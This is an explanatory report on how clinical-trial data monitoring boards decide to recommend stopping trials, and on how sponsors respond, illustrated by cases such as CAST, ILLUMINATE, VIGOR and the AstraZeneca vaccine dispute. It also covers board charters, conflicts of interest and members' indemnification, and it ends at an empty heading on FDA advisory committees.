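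A board may wait longer to stop a trial if the treatment has other benefits or doctors already believe in it. Milrinone helped people with heart failure to exercise, and some might have accepted a higher risk of death in return. The board of the PROMISE trial therefore waited until the harm was clear, at 168 deaths on milrinone and 127 on placebo. The board of VEST, a trial of the heart drug vesnarinone, also continued after a benefit had become very unlikely, because a smaller trial had suggested that the drug more than halved deaths. VEST ended with 292 deaths on the higher dose and 242 on placebo. DeMets and colleagues note that waiting gave a more definitive result, but patients in both trials kept taking a drug that was probably killing some of them.

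Early signs of harm can also be false alarms, and a board that treats every worrying trend as proof may discard a useful drug. In the ISIS-1 trial of atenolol after a heart attack, the board at first saw more deaths among patients taking the drug, with a z-score of about −2. It let the trial continue, and among 16,000 patients atenolol turned out to reduce deaths by 15%.

### CAST

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested encainide and flecainide, two drugs that doctors were already prescribing widely to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. People who have these heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs were very good at suppressing these heartbeats, but no trial had shown that they saved lives.

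CAST's investigators planned to enrol 4,400 heart attack survivors and follow them for three years. They first tried each patient on one or more of three drugs, the third being moricizine. If a drug suppressed at least 80% of the patient's irregular beats, they randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo, so CAST tested the drugs in people for whom they seemed to be working.

In *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, DeMets and Friedman describe how the trial's monitoring board reached its decision. At its first meeting, before any patient had enrolled, the board added a boundary for harm, which it called advisory and did not expect to need.

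| Date and patients | Events counted | On the drugs | On placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1988, all three drugs | Sudden deaths reported to the board | 19 | 3 |
| September 1988, all three drugs | The same, including deaths reported late | 22 | 10 |
| April 1989, encainide and flecainide | Sudden deaths and cardiac arrests | 33 | 9 |
| April 1989, encainide and flecainide | All deaths | 56 | 22 |
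| Final count, encainide and flecainide | All deaths, plus cardiac arrests that patients survived | 63 | 26 |

In September 1988 the board saw 19 sudden deaths in one group and 3 in the other, but did not know which group was taking the drugs. Only about 5% of the expected deaths had occurred, so the board made no recommendation and planned to meet again in six months. In January 1989 the centre that handled the data warned the trial's government sponsor that the gap was widening. The board learned which group was which during a conference call in March. It asked the statisticians to confirm that they had not mixed up the groups, and the hospitals to look for unreported deaths.

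When the board met in April, only about 15% of the expected sudden deaths had occurred, but the results had crossed the boundary for harm. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 7.7% of patients on encainide or flecainide had died after an average of ten months, compared with 3.0% on placebo. The board recommended stopping both drugs and told the sponsor the same day.

The September figures of 19 and 3 had already crossed the boundary, but with the late reports included, the figures were 22 and 10, which did not cross it. If the board had recommended stopping in September, the evidence for its recommendation would have weakened as the missing reports came in.

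The board let the moricizine part of the trial continue because few patients had taken the drug and the early results slightly favoured it. The investigators also added a placebo group to the two-week period in which patients first tried the drug. By July 1991, 15 patients on moricizine and 3 on placebo had died suddenly during those two weeks. In the main trial, conditional power had fallen below 10%, and the board recommended stopping moricizine too.

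### ILLUMINATE

*Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) describes the ILLUMINATE trial of torcetrapib, a drug made by Pfizer. All 15,067 participants took atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, and half also took torcetrapib. After a year, torcetrapib had raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, by 72% and lowered LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, by 25%. Doctors associate higher HDL with a lower risk of heart disease.

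On 2 December 2006, the board recommended stopping the trial because 82 patients on torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the control group. The same day, Pfizer ended the trial and announced that it was abandoning the drug. When the investigators had collected all the data, the death counts were 93 and 59, and patients on torcetrapib had also suffered 25% more major cardiovascular events.

The figures of 82 and 51 give a z of about −2.7. A difference of that size in torcetrapib's favour would not have met the Haybittle–Peto threshold of 3 for stopping early. In the other direction, it was enough to stop the trial for harm, because the drug was supposed to prevent deaths and there was no sign that it did.

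### Whether early stopping exaggerates benefit

In the worked example, lowagliflozin appeared to prevent 40% of heart attacks at the first look and 28% at the fourth. A drug's apparent effect rises and falls by chance during a trial, and a board is most likely to stop the trial when the effect happens to be high. The published result then tends to exaggerate the benefit. *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit* calls this stopping at a "random high". Stricter boundaries make it rarer, but only extreme results cross them early, and those results are often overestimates.

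Many trials that stop early for benefit are small. *The orthopaedic trauma literature* summarises a 2005 review by Montori and colleagues of 143 trials that stopped for this reason. Half had stopped after 66 or fewer events, such as deaths or heart attacks, and the typical trial reported a 47% reduction in risk, a larger effect than most drugs have.

Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, tried to measure the exaggeration by comparing 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that addressed the same questions but had not. On average, the relative risk in the early-stopping trials was 0.71 times that in the others. For example, if the other trials of a drug showed a 20% reduction in risk, a trial that stopped early would typically show a reduction of about 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions,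 the pooled results of the other trials showed no significant benefit. The gap was largest for trials that had stopped with fewer than 500 events, and having a formal stopping rule made no clear difference.

Some statisticians reply that this comparison is unfair. Suppose ten identical trials test the same drug, each with a boundary for stopping early for benefit. The trials that stop early tend to be those where chance made the drug look better, so the trials that run to completion underestimate the benefit on average. The gap between the two groups is then larger than the amount by which the stopped trials exaggerate the benefit. Schou and Marschner (2013), in *Meta-analysis of clinical trials with early stopping*, used simulations to show that leaving out the trials that stopped early makes a treatment look worse than it is. This objection matters less when the completed trials had no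 boundary for benefit, because they could not have stopped early for that reason.

Freidlin and Korn (*Stopping clinical trials early for benefit*, 2009) calculated that early stopping exaggerates a treatment's benefit only negligibly if the trial has a well-designed stopping boundary and collects at least half of its planned data before stopping. Statisticians can also use methods that DeMets and Lan describe to correct the range of plausible effects for early stopping.

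The two sides agree that a trial stopped after a few dozen events is a poor guide to how well a treatment works. They disagree more about what boards should do. Continuing the trial gives future patients a better estimate, but it leaves people in the comparison group without a treatment that is probably better. *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial* points out that researchers who begin or continue a similar trial after another has stopped implicitly reject this ethical argument for stopping, because they are still assigning patients to the comparison group.

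Stopping early also leaves less time to discover side effects or to learn how long a benefit lasts. The FDA advises boards and sponsors to consider both before ending a trial for benefit, and says that sponsors may consult the agency before acting on a board's recommendation to do so.

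## Whether a monitoring board can halt a trial

A monitoring board can only recommend that a trial stop, although people often say that a board "halted" one. Pfizer ended the ILLUMINATE trial on the day the monitoring board advised it to, but it could have refused. In 2006 the FDA called boards advisory "in almost all cases", and its 2024 draft guidance leaves the final decision to the sponsor without listing any exceptions. Some sponsors delegate the decision to a steering committee. If a public institute sponsors the trial, the institute decides, so the CAST board made its recommendations to the NIH's heart institute.

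### Who can do what

Suppose the board of the lowagliflozin trial sees that 22 patients on the drug and 8 on placebo have had heart attacks, and wants the trial to stop.

| Action | Who can take it | In the lowagliflozin trial |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending a stop | The DSMB | The board advises Green Pharmaceuticals to end the trial. The company can refuse. |
| Ordering a stop | The sponsor | The company ends the trial at every hospital. If patients are in immediate danger, it can act before consulting the FDA. |
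| Refusing permission to continue | The FDA or an IRB | The FDA imposes a clinical hold, or an IRB withdraws its approval at the hospitals it oversees. |
| Making disagreement costly | Board members, doctors, public funders and investors | Members resign, doctors stop recruiting patients or shareholders sell. The company can still continue. |

### Why sponsors usually accept advice to stop

Once Green Pharmaceuticals receives the board's recommendation, its executives know that lowagliflozin may be causing heart attacks, and they are responsible for every patient who keeps taking it. If one of those patients has a heart attack, the board's letter could become evidence in a lawsuit.

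FDA rules also make it hard to keep such a warning private. The company must investigate whether the board's finding is reportable. If the company concludes that there is a reasonable possibility that lowagliflozin caused the extra heart attacks, it must tell the FDA and every doctor running the trial, and the doctors generally have to tell their IRBs. The FDA recommends that companies report every safety recommendation, such as advice to lower the dose, even when the harm is milder.

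Board members can also resign. A company that lost its board during a trial would have to recruit another and explain to regulators what had happened. The 2024 draft says that a board's charter should include a procedure for telling the FDA when members are removed or the board is disbanded, and why. That would make it harder for a company to replace a difficult board quietly.

The weak point in this system is that the board's warning reaches the FDA through the company, which makes the first judgement about whether the drug is to blame. Cox (2016) reported that after the LIGHT trial, Bruce Psaty and Joshua Sharfstein suggested that the FDA consider having boards report interim results directly to the agency instead of to the company. That would remove the company's control over the information, but it would also unblind the FDA staff who have to judge any changes to the trial.

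Most of these pressures apply when a board recommends stopping a trial because of harm. If it recommends stopping because the treatment is unlikely to work, the company may have no new danger to report and can argue more plausibly that patients lose little by continuing.

### Clinical holds

The FDA can impose a clinical hold on a proposed or running trial, for example because the drug exposes patients to an unreasonable and significant risk. During a full hold, the company cannot start new patients on the drug. Patients already taking it must stop, unless the FDA decides that continuing is safer for them.

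AstraZeneca found in 2020 that the FDA's permission matters much more than a panel's advice. In early September the company paused its COVID-19 vaccine trials worldwide because a volunteer in Britain had developed a serious neurological condition. The FDA learned of the pause from a news report, according to *AstraZeneca’s U.S. trial results debacle further widens its credibility gap* (Kahn, 2021). An independent panel soon concluded that there was no clear evidence against the vaccine, and trials resumed in much of the world after seven days.

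In the United States the pause lasted seven weeks. The FDA wanted data from earlier trials of Oxford vaccines that used the same technology, and AstraZeneca reportedly took more than a month to supply them. The agency let the trial restart on 23 October, according to *An Appraisal of the Current Scenario in Vaccine Research for COVID-19*.

The FDA does not routinely settle arguments between boards and sponsors. It said in 2006 that it would "rarely, if ever" tell a sponsor whether to accept a recommendation to end a trial. Its staff usually stay blinded, so they may not know there is a reason for a hold until the sponsor tells them.

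### What the guidance expects when a sponsor disagrees

The FDA advises boards to put a recommendation in writing and to discuss it with the sponsor, so that the sponsor can ask questions. The two sides may reach a compromise at this stage. A board worried about side effects can suggest lowering the dose, excluding the patients most at risk, warning participants, or suspending recruitment until more is known. The board should write down its reasons in a form the sponsor can pass on to the FDA and IRBs.

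A sponsor can have good reasons to hesitate before stopping a trial early. For example, the FDA might want more evidence than a shortened trial can provide. In 2006 the agency strongly recommended that sponsors consult it before ending any trial set up to investigate a safety concern, as LIGHT was.

The 2024 draft guidance has no procedure for resolving a disagreement that discussion fails to settle. It also does not mention resignation or give boards a way to contact the FDA directly. A charter can fill some of these gaps, and members' contracts affect how safely they can speak out.

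### Argos continues against its board's advice

Argos Therapeutics was developing rocapuldencel-T, a personalised treatment for advanced kidney cancer made from a patient's own immune cells and genetic material from their tumour. Its ADAPT trial assigned 462 patients to sunitinib, a standard drug, either alone or with the new treatment. The main measure of success was how long patients lived.

According to Argos Therapeutics' *Argos Reports Interim Results Of The ADAPT Trial*, the board recommended stopping the trial for futility in February 2017, after three quarters of the planned 290 deaths had occurred. Median survival was 27.7 months with the new treatment and 32.4 months without it. The hazard ratio for death was 1.10, well above the futility boundary of 0.98, although the range of uncertainty included a modest benefit. The board did not raise a safety problem.

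Argos decided to continue the trial while it studied the data and consulted the FDA. It argued that the treatment works by building up long-term immune memory and might need more time. Half of the patients had been in the trial for less than 20 months, and more than half in each group were still alive. The trial's two principal investigators took part in the discussion, and one, Robert Figlin, told BioWorld that he wanted to see longer-term data. The trial had finished recruiting in 2015, so continuing it did not expose new patients to the treatment.

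Argos also looked for encouraging signs in the results. Among the first third of patients to enrol, median survival was 30.1 months with the treatment and 22.2 months without it. But Argos chose this subgroup after seeing the overall results, and the subgroup's hazard ratio of 0.88 was too uncertain to rule out either a large benefit or substantial harm.

Argos also reported that, among patients who had received at least seven doses, those with stronger immune responses tended to live longer. This is weak evidence that the treatment helped, because healthier patients may both respond more strongly and live longer.

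Argos's shares fell by more than 66% after the board's recommendation became known, according to BioPharma Dive. In April 2018, 14 months after the board recommended stopping the trial, the company ended it because of further interim results (Argos Therapeutics, 2018). The board had no power to stop the trial itself, and the fall in the share price did not force the company to stop it either.

### CONVINCE

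A board cannot keep a trial going if the sponsor wants to end it. The CONVINCE trial compared Covera, a slow-release form of the blood pressure drug verapamil, with two older drugs. It began in 1996 and enrolled 16,602 patients at 661 centres in 15 countries. Academic researchers designed it and then sought company funding, partly because of concerns that older forms of drugs like verapamil might cause cancer and heart problems.

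The trial's sponsor, G.D. Searle, became part of Pharmacia in April 2000, and the company ended the trial that year, two years early. The lead researcher, Henry Black, told the Associated Press that the company cited "commercial reasons" without elaborating. It had already spent about $50 million. Only the monitoring board knew the interim results, so they were not the company's reason for stopping. The news reports do not mention whether the company consulted the board.

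Black told HealthDay (2003) that the company would have continued the trial if it had known the results, because verapamil was within a few events of proving better than the older drugs. The final figures do not support his confidence. Patients on verapamil had 18% fewer heart attacks but 15% more strokes, and the trial did not establish that verapamil was as good as the older drugs. About 40% of patients in each group had stopped taking their assigned drugs by the end, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Controlled ONset Verapamil INvestigation of Cardiovascular Endpoints Trial* (2010).

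Three years after the trial ended, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published the unfinished study with an editorial by Psaty and Drummond Rennie, who argued that medical research carries a responsibility that "transcends quarterly business plans". Rennie thought doctors would hesitate to join such long trials without written assurance that the sponsor would finish them.

LIGHT, too, ended although its board had recommended continuing.

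### The AstraZeneca dispute

In March 2021 the monitoring board for AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine trial objected to how the company described its results. The trial had about 32,000 participants in the United States, Chile and Peru. The NIH had appointed the board's 11 experts to oversee trials of all the major federally supported COVID-19 vaccines.

The board first saw data up to 17 February, which gave an efficacy of 79%, meaning that vaccinated people developed symptomatic COVID-19 at about a fifth of the rate in the placebo group. The board considered the figure unstable because reviewers had not yet decided whether many possible cases were real. By 16 March the figure was 75%, and the board calculated that it could fall to 69% once reviewers had examined 33 remaining cases. The board agreed that the company should receive the data but strongly recommended resolving those cases.

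On 22 March AstraZeneca announced the 79% figure, and the NIH published its own favourable release, *Investigational AstraZeneca vaccine prevents COVID-19* (2021). Late that night the board wrote to the company and to government officials that AstraZeneca had published the figure "most favorable for the study" instead of the most recent and complete one. The *Washington Post* obtained the letter, and The Nation Thailand's *AstraZeneca used 'outdated and potentially misleading' data* (2021) describes it in detail.

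Early the next morning the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of the NIH, made the objection public. In a statement reprinted in American Pharmaceutical Review's *NIH Releases Statement on AstraZeneca Vaccine*, the institute urged the company to work with the board and publish up-to-date figures. AstraZeneca replied that it had fixed the February cut-off in advance and that newer results were consistent with the announcement. It promised a fuller analysis within 48 hours.

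| Data | Efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 |
|---|---|
| Up to 17 February, announced on 22 March | 79% |
| Up to 16 March, cited in the board's letter | 75%, possibly falling to 69% |
| Primary analysis, announced on 25 March | 76% |
| Up to 30 July, published later | 67% |

The analysis AstraZeneca (2021) released on 25 March included 190 cases, 49 more than the first announcement. Its result was closer to the company's original figure than to the board's worst case. Choosing a cut-off in advance is good practice because it stops a company from picking the date on which its product looks best, but the board complained that AstraZeneca knew of later, less favourable data and left them out.

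The 67% figure in *Durability of protection and immunogenicity of AZD1222 (ChAdOx1 nCoV-19) COVID-19 vaccine* covers a longer period, so it cannot show who was right in March.

The board had argued with AstraZeneca in private for weeks without persuading the company. AstraZeneca published new figures within three days of the letter, once a government institute had publicly supported the board. In an ordinary company trial, the board has no government institute to support it.

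Publicity also had a drawback. Anthony Fauci, the institute's director, thought the vaccine was probably very good and that the dispute obscured this. Adrian Hill of Oxford, one of the vaccine's developers, called the board's behaviour "extraordinary" and asked what it would do to public confidence. Other scientists blamed AstraZeneca but also worried that people might refuse the vaccine.

### How often sponsors reject a board's advice

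No one seems to have a reliable count of how often sponsors reject their boards' recommendations. Boards report in confidence, and outsiders usually learn of a disagreement only if a company has to inform investors, as Argos did, or if someone makes it public. FDA advisory committees usually vote in public, so researchers can compare their votes with the agency's decisions.

Experienced board members say open conflict is rare. David DeMets, who had served on boards for nearly half a century, said during the AstraZeneca dispute that sponsors seldom present results in a way that contradicts the board's interpretation. Stephen Evans of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine said that boards and investigators disagree about results, but usually in private. Neither estimated how often sponsors refuse to stop a trial.

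Records of discontinued trials omit trials that continued against a board's advice, so they cannot show how often sponsors reject that advice. They do show how often sponsors stop trials for other reasons. *General characteristics and reasons for the discontinuation of drug clinical trials* examined 312 discontinued trials in mainland China. Companies stopped 84 of them for commercial or strategic reasons, while 11 ended on a monitoring board's suggestion, mainly because of serious safety concerns.

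## Charters, conflicts of interest and indemnification of monitoring boards

The sponsor of a trial usually chooses the members of its monitoring board, pays them and writes their contracts, although the board is meant to be independent. Green Pharmaceuticals, for example, would hire the people who might later advise it to abandon lowagliflozin. Sponsors try to protect the board's independence with conflict-of-interest rules, a charter that sets out how the board works and, in some trials, a promise to cover members' legal costs.

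### How sponsors choose and pay members

Birck, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025), in *A Sponsor’s Best Practice and Operating Principles to Manage Data Monitoring Committees*, describe how Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company that employs them, sets up its monitoring boards. Someone in the safety department works out what expertise a board needs, and an internal committee reviews the proposal. Boards typically have three to six members, including a statistician. The company checks candidates for conflicts of interest and signs contracts with them. It then blocks their names in its directories of experts so nobody else at the company approaches them for other work while they serve.

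The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI), a partnership founded by the FDA and Duke University, has also studied monitoring boards. It surveyed 143 board members and organisers, held focus groups with 43 people and then brought 54 experts together for two days in July 2015 (Calis, Archdeacon and colleagues, 2017, *Recommendations for data monitoring committees from the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative*).

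CTTI's *Data Monitoring Committees Project Expert Meeting* (2015) reports that sponsors found most of the surveyed board members through recommendations or earlier board service, and usually contacted them directly. It also reports that 92% of the members had never had formal training for the job. *Ethical preparedness of data monitoring committees (DMCs) to oversee international clinical trials*, based on interviews with 22 members in Africa, the Americas, South Asia and the UK, found that many thought recruitment was somewhat exclusive.

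Board members who depend on sponsors for their next appointment may be reluctant to upset them. CTTI's survey and focus groups suggested that boards nonetheless work independently, with little contact with the sponsor once the charter is agreed. But this was largely the judgement of people who serve on boards or organise them.

Members receive a fee for each meeting or hour, which the sponsor sets separately for each person because the chair usually has more work. In 2014 Fleming and colleagues suggested that an outside body recruit and pay members. In 2017 they accepted that sponsors could properly do both, but offered an alternative in which the academics on a trial's steering committee recruit the board and the trial's data centre pays it. The sponsor would still provide the money but would not choose the members. They had also advised in 2014 against meetings at resorts and dinners with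 the sponsor the night before a meeting.

### What independence means

Financial independence means a member cannot gain or lose money depending on the trial's result. Owning the sponsor's shares and working for a rival are obvious conflicts. Novo Nordisk won't appoint anyone who advises a competitor or sits on the monitoring board for a competitor's similar drug.

Members also need professional independence from the trial. They should not have helped develop the drug or be treating any of the trial's patients. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, describes independent members as "completely uninvolved in the running of the trial" and safe from unfair influence by anyone involved.

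Intellectual independence is harder to define. A scientist who has spent a career arguing that a type of drug works may find it hard to accept that it is killing people. Some experts at the CTTI meeting thought that commitments like this could distort judgement even more than money. Others warned that almost every expert has opinions, and that an opinion is a conflict only if it is strong enough to make a member less interested in judging the trial fairly.

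The same concern applies to government agencies. The NIH does not profit from a successful trial, but its staff may have designed the study or argued for its funding. Many specialists therefore want to keep them out of closed sessions too, although Fleming and colleagues note that this is still disputed.

Boards also limit their contact with regulators. The experts at the CTTI meeting agreed that a board should contact the FDA only with the sponsor's permission. Some worried that a board that could contact the agency directly might send it a recommendation before the sponsor could respond. Others pointed out that without direct contact, the agency might never learn that a sponsor had rejected its board's advice. To help the FDA's scientists understand the work of boards better, Fleming and colleagues would let them observe or even join boards, ideally in areas of medicine they do not regulate.

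Strict conflict-of-interest rules can leave a sponsor with nobody to appoint, because senior researchers in a field have often worked with the companies in it. Calis and colleagues recommend tolerating minor connections, such as having served on a board for another of the sponsor's drugs, as long as members disclose them. They also recommend that members report new connections at every meeting and leave the board if a conflict is serious. Some experts argued that a board could include people with conflicts if the conflicts balanced one another, but that balance may be lost when members miss a meeting.

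The sponsor usually decides what counts as a conflict. Birck and colleagues complain that official guidelines do not define the term clearly, so companies have to make subjective judgements. Novo Nordisk has asked some members to choose between the board and another activity, and has occasionally ended a member's contract during a trial. It says this rarely happens, but a company with this power could use it to remove a member it found inconvenient.

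The FDA's 2024 draft guidance recommends excluding people with strong views on the merits of the treatment from monitoring boards. Hayes (2024), in *Industry advises practical fixes for new FDA guidance on data monitoring committees*, reports that companies asked for more flexibility. PhRMA, the drug industry's main US trade group, argued that there are too few qualified people for the growing number of boards. Samsung Bioepis, a South Korean drug maker, said that the shortage was worst in rare diseases and that disclosure could sometimes replace exclusion.

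The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation objected that the draft had dropped the 2006 guidance's provision for patient representatives. It wanted the FDA to recommend including people with the disease or their close relatives, who may well have strong views about a treatment. The comment period closed in April 2024, but the FDA had not issued a final version by August 2026.

### The charter, clause by clause

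A board and its sponsor normally agree on a charter before the first patient enrols, but outsiders seldom see it. For *Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials* (2025), Eckstein, Ibrahim and colleagues asked the researchers behind 18 published COVID-19 trials for their charters and received four. They eventually collected 13, eight from publicly sponsored trials and five from commercial ones. Three of the commercial charters had become available only through lawsuits. The sample is too small and unusual to show what most charters contain, but it can be compared with the advice of CTTI (2025) and of Fleming and colleagues.

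| Clause | Recommended practice | The 13 charters |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | At least one clinician who knows the disease and one statistician | 11 described the expertise needed, and all of these required both |
| Meetings | A regular schedule, with freedom to call extra meetings | Schedules ranged from fixed dates to "normally once per year" |
| Data access | Unblinded results on both benefits and harms | 10 provided unblinded data, and one company's charter allowed only blinded data |
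| Decisions | Consensus | 5 preferred consensus with a vote as a last resort, and 3 relied on voting |
| Sponsor's response | A procedure for passing on the sponsor's response | 3 set a deadline for a response |
| Disputes with the sponsor | A procedure agreed in advance | 2 had one |
| Indemnification | A promise by the sponsor to protect members | 1 mentioned it |

The membership clause may also provide for an ethicist, a patient advocate or another specialist. Six of the 13 charters let the board consult or appoint extra experts, which can matter if a drug causes a kind of harm that no member was chosen to assess.

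A quorum clause sets how many members must attend before the board can make a recommendation, but the number alone may not be enough. If the lowagliflozin board has five members and a quorum of three, it could meet to interpret the heart attacks without its only statistician.

The meeting schedule has to allow for emergencies. CTTI would let a board call an extra meeting or ask for a new analysis without telling the sponsor, because the request could reveal that something was wrong. Some charters limit the number of meetings or restrict the board to safety data, and Fleming and colleagues object to both restrictions. In its comments on the FDA's draft, PhRMA said that some boards do not need to evaluate effectiveness and asked the FDA to let each charter specify whether its board should.

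Fleming and colleagues prefer consensus to voting because members have different expertise, and a long discussion lets them use all of it. A split vote could also give a sponsor an excuse to side with the minority. If members still disagree, Calis and colleagues recommend recording the disagreement in the minutes. The board can describe it to the sponsor without saying who took which side.

The charter also names who receives the board's recommendation. These should be leaders with the authority to act on it, rather than the team running the trial, who may be too attached to the project. At Novo Nordisk, the chair has 24 hours to send a signed recommendation so that the company can forward it to regulators and ethics committees on time.

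If the sponsor rejects the board's recommendation, CTTI advises it to send regulators and IRBs the written recommendation and its reasons for rejecting it, so that they could reach their own conclusions and use their own powers. This advice is not binding. Of the two charters that covered disputes, one provided for an outside arbitrator and the other allowed the board to disband.

CTTI recommends that charters include an amendment procedure, though a short charter based on general principles should seldom need amending. But charters have grown longer and more legalistic. Fleming and colleagues complained in 2014 that members regularly had to approve and sign new versions during a trial. They argue that a charter should guide the board, not read like a contract. Experts at CTTI's meeting added that detailed charters and contracts can expose members to legal liability. A member who departs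 from a written procedure for a good reason may have to defend that choice in court.

### Who might sue a board member

Suppose the lowagliflozin board sees a worrying number of heart attacks but decides to wait for more data, and a patient then dies. The patient's family might sue the members for not acting sooner. If the board instead recommends stopping the trial and the company's shares collapse, investors and laid-off employees might sue.

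Few monitoring boards have faced lawsuits, but in 2017 Fleming and colleagues reported, from conversations with those involved, that several board members had been defendants or had given sworn testimony over the previous decade. A lawsuit can take a great deal of a member's time and money, even if the member wins.

Indemnification is the sponsor's promise to pay a member's legal costs and damages. Members often have no protection unless their contract provides it. They are not the sponsor's employees, so the sponsor's own arrangements do not cover them, and many universities regard work on a company's board as a private activity.

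Sponsors often hire board members on the standard contract they use for consultants who help develop a product. Such a contract may require the consultant to indemnify the company, which makes sense if a contractor's bad work could get the company sued. Applied to a board member, the clause protects the wrong party, and a doctor paid for a few meetings could become responsible for a drug company's legal costs. DeMets, Fleming and colleagues (2004), in *Liability issues for data monitoring committee members*, found that agreements in company trials sometimes protected only the sponsor. Government trials typically had no signed agreement.

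DeMets and colleagues proposed model wording to correct this, and in 2018 Fleming and colleagues published a similar version. Under the 2018 wording:

- The sponsor pays for claims that other people bring against the member over the board's work, including reasonable lawyers' fees.
- The sponsor does not have to pay if a court finds that the claim resulted from the member's gross negligence, wilful misconduct or fraud.
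- The member must tell the sponsor promptly about a claim, help with the defence and not settle without the sponsor's consent.
- The protection continues after the contract ends.

The word "gross" matters because almost any claim against a board would allege ordinary negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. A contract that excludes negligence may therefore not protect a member when they need it. In 2014 Fleming and colleagues remarked that most lawyers would not accept such an exclusion in their own car insurance. Fleming and colleagues also feared that unprotected members would recommend stopping a trial at the first sign of a side effect, even if more data might show that the drug was worth the risk.

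In 2017, Fleming and colleagues still saw contracts that made members indemnify the sponsor, or that excluded negligence without explaining who would decide whether a member had been negligent. Other contracts protected members only if they used the sponsor's lawyers, so a member whose interests differed from the sponsor's would have to rely on lawyers the sponsor had chosen. Fleming and colleagues want members to be able to choose their own lawyers, although the 2018 wording does not explicitly give them that right.

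Some of the experts consulted for the 2017 article worried that full protection would make boards reckless. Others replied that companies and universities routinely protect their employees, and that car insurance usually covers careless drivers, without any obvious rise in irresponsible behaviour. Most of the panel favoured strong protection. Many of the article's authors serve on boards and would benefit from it, but the panel also included people from drug companies, which would have to pay for it.

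In government trials, the federal Antideficiency Act prohibits the NIH from indemnifying board members who do not work for the government. Fleming and colleagues suggest that a member's university or the trial's coordinating centre could provide cover instead, or that members could join a group insurance plan.

By 2018 more companies were indemnifying board members, but very often only those who asked for it. Negotiations could be long, so Fleming and colleagues proposed a public list of sponsors that had already accepted wording like theirs. CTTI's project did not formally address indemnification. Only one of the 13 charters that Eckstein and colleagues examined mentions it, although members may have had protection in separate contracts. In July 2025 Fleming still listed indemnification as an issue in slides for EFSPI (2025), a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry.

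### Confidentiality and speaking out

A board member's contract usually includes a promise of confidentiality that lasts well beyond the trial. The promise protects interim results while the trial is running, but afterwards it can prevent members from correcting a sponsor that misrepresents the findings. Fleming and colleagues say this is rare but has happened in both company and government trials. If the published paper thanks the board by name, readers may assume that its members agree with the sponsor's account.

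A member who speaks out anyway risks being sued by the company for breach of contract. The model indemnification wording excludes claims brought by the sponsor, so the company would not have to pay for the member's defence.

Some charters add their own restrictions. In one of the public trials that Eckstein and colleagues studied, the board could disband over an irreconcilable difference. But its members could not publicly reveal their recommendation or the sponsor's final decision, so a member who resigned in protest could not explain why.

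Fleming and colleagues propose a mediator whom both the board and the sponsor accept as impartial. Each would explain its position in private, and the mediator would give an opinion on what the public should be told. An industry association, a professional society or the National Academy of Medicine could choose the mediators. Board members could then raise concerns with an outsider without going to the press.

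The mediator would have no power to make a sponsor publish anything. Fleming and colleagues expect companies to take part because they value their reputation for honest science, so the process would probably work worst with companies that care least about that reputation.

### VIGOR

Merck sponsored the VIGOR trial, which enrolled 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to test whether its painkiller Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems than an older drug, naproxen. In a reply to the *BMJ* article *What have we learnt from Vioxx?*, the company said the monitoring board consisted of highly qualified outside rheumatologists and gastroenterologists and a biostatistician. These specialists suited a trial about arthritis and stomach problems, but Merck's list included no cardiologist, and the main danger turned out to be heart problems.

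On 18 November 1999 the board discussed "excess deaths and cardiovascular adverse experiences" among patients on Vioxx, according to *Most Recent Vioxx Study Shows Merck Will Need More Than Courtroom Theatrics* (2005), published on a website for people suing Merck. The board let the trial continue. Thomas Schnitzer, a researcher who had run trials of all the major drugs of this type, told Pharm Exec's *thought leader scientific expression* that the board decided it needed to look at heart problems and set a cut-off date for collecting the data.

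The results showed that patients on Vioxx had suffered five times as many heart attacks as those on naproxen, according to *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)*. The paper that Merck submitted to the *New England Journal of Medicine* in May 2000 included only 17 of the 20 heart attacks in the Vioxx group. The journal's editors later published an expression of concern about the three missing cases. Schnitzer attributed the omission to the board's cut-off date.

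The board had some reason to hesitate in 1999. VIGOR had no placebo group, so the difference in heart attacks could have meant that Vioxx was harming the heart or that naproxen was protecting it. Which explanation was right mattered less to the patients in the trial, because those on Vioxx were having more heart attacks either way. A later trial showed that Vioxx could cause heart problems and death. According to NPR's *Q&A* (2006), its safety panel stopped that trial immediately in 2004, and Vioxx came off the market worldwide.

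Critics have also questioned the independence of the VIGOR board's chair, Michael Weinblatt. NPR's *Timeline* (2007) reports that on 7 February 2000 he disclosed that he and his wife owned $72,975 of Merck shares. By then the board had already discussed the heart problems. Eight days later Merck offered him a place on an advisory board for Vioxx. On 6 March he signed a contract for 12 days' work over two years at $5,000 a day. A Merck employee also sat on the monitoring board and took its minutes.

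Curt Furberg of Wake Forest University said that the contract could look like a reward for loyalty. Weinblatt strongly denied any conflict, saying the monitoring board had finished its work before he became an adviser. The board's formal meetings were over when he signed the contract, but some patients were still taking the trial drugs. This does not prove that money affected the board's decision to let the trial continue.

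The dispute over the contract depends partly on when a board's work ends, which many charters leave unclear. Eight of the 13 charters Eckstein and colleagues examined have no provision on the board's role after the trial. Another keeps members on the board until the main analysis is complete, so under its terms a chair in Weinblatt's position would still have been serving when he agreed to work for Merck.

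## How FDA advisers are chosen and their conflicts managed

The FDA chooses its own advisers, whereas sponsors usually choose the members of monitoring boards. Federal law treats most FDA advisers as temporary government employees. An adviser who owned Merck shares, as the chair of the VIGOR monitoring board did, would have to report them before a meeting on a Merck drug and would normally need official permission to take part.

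### Who sits on a committee

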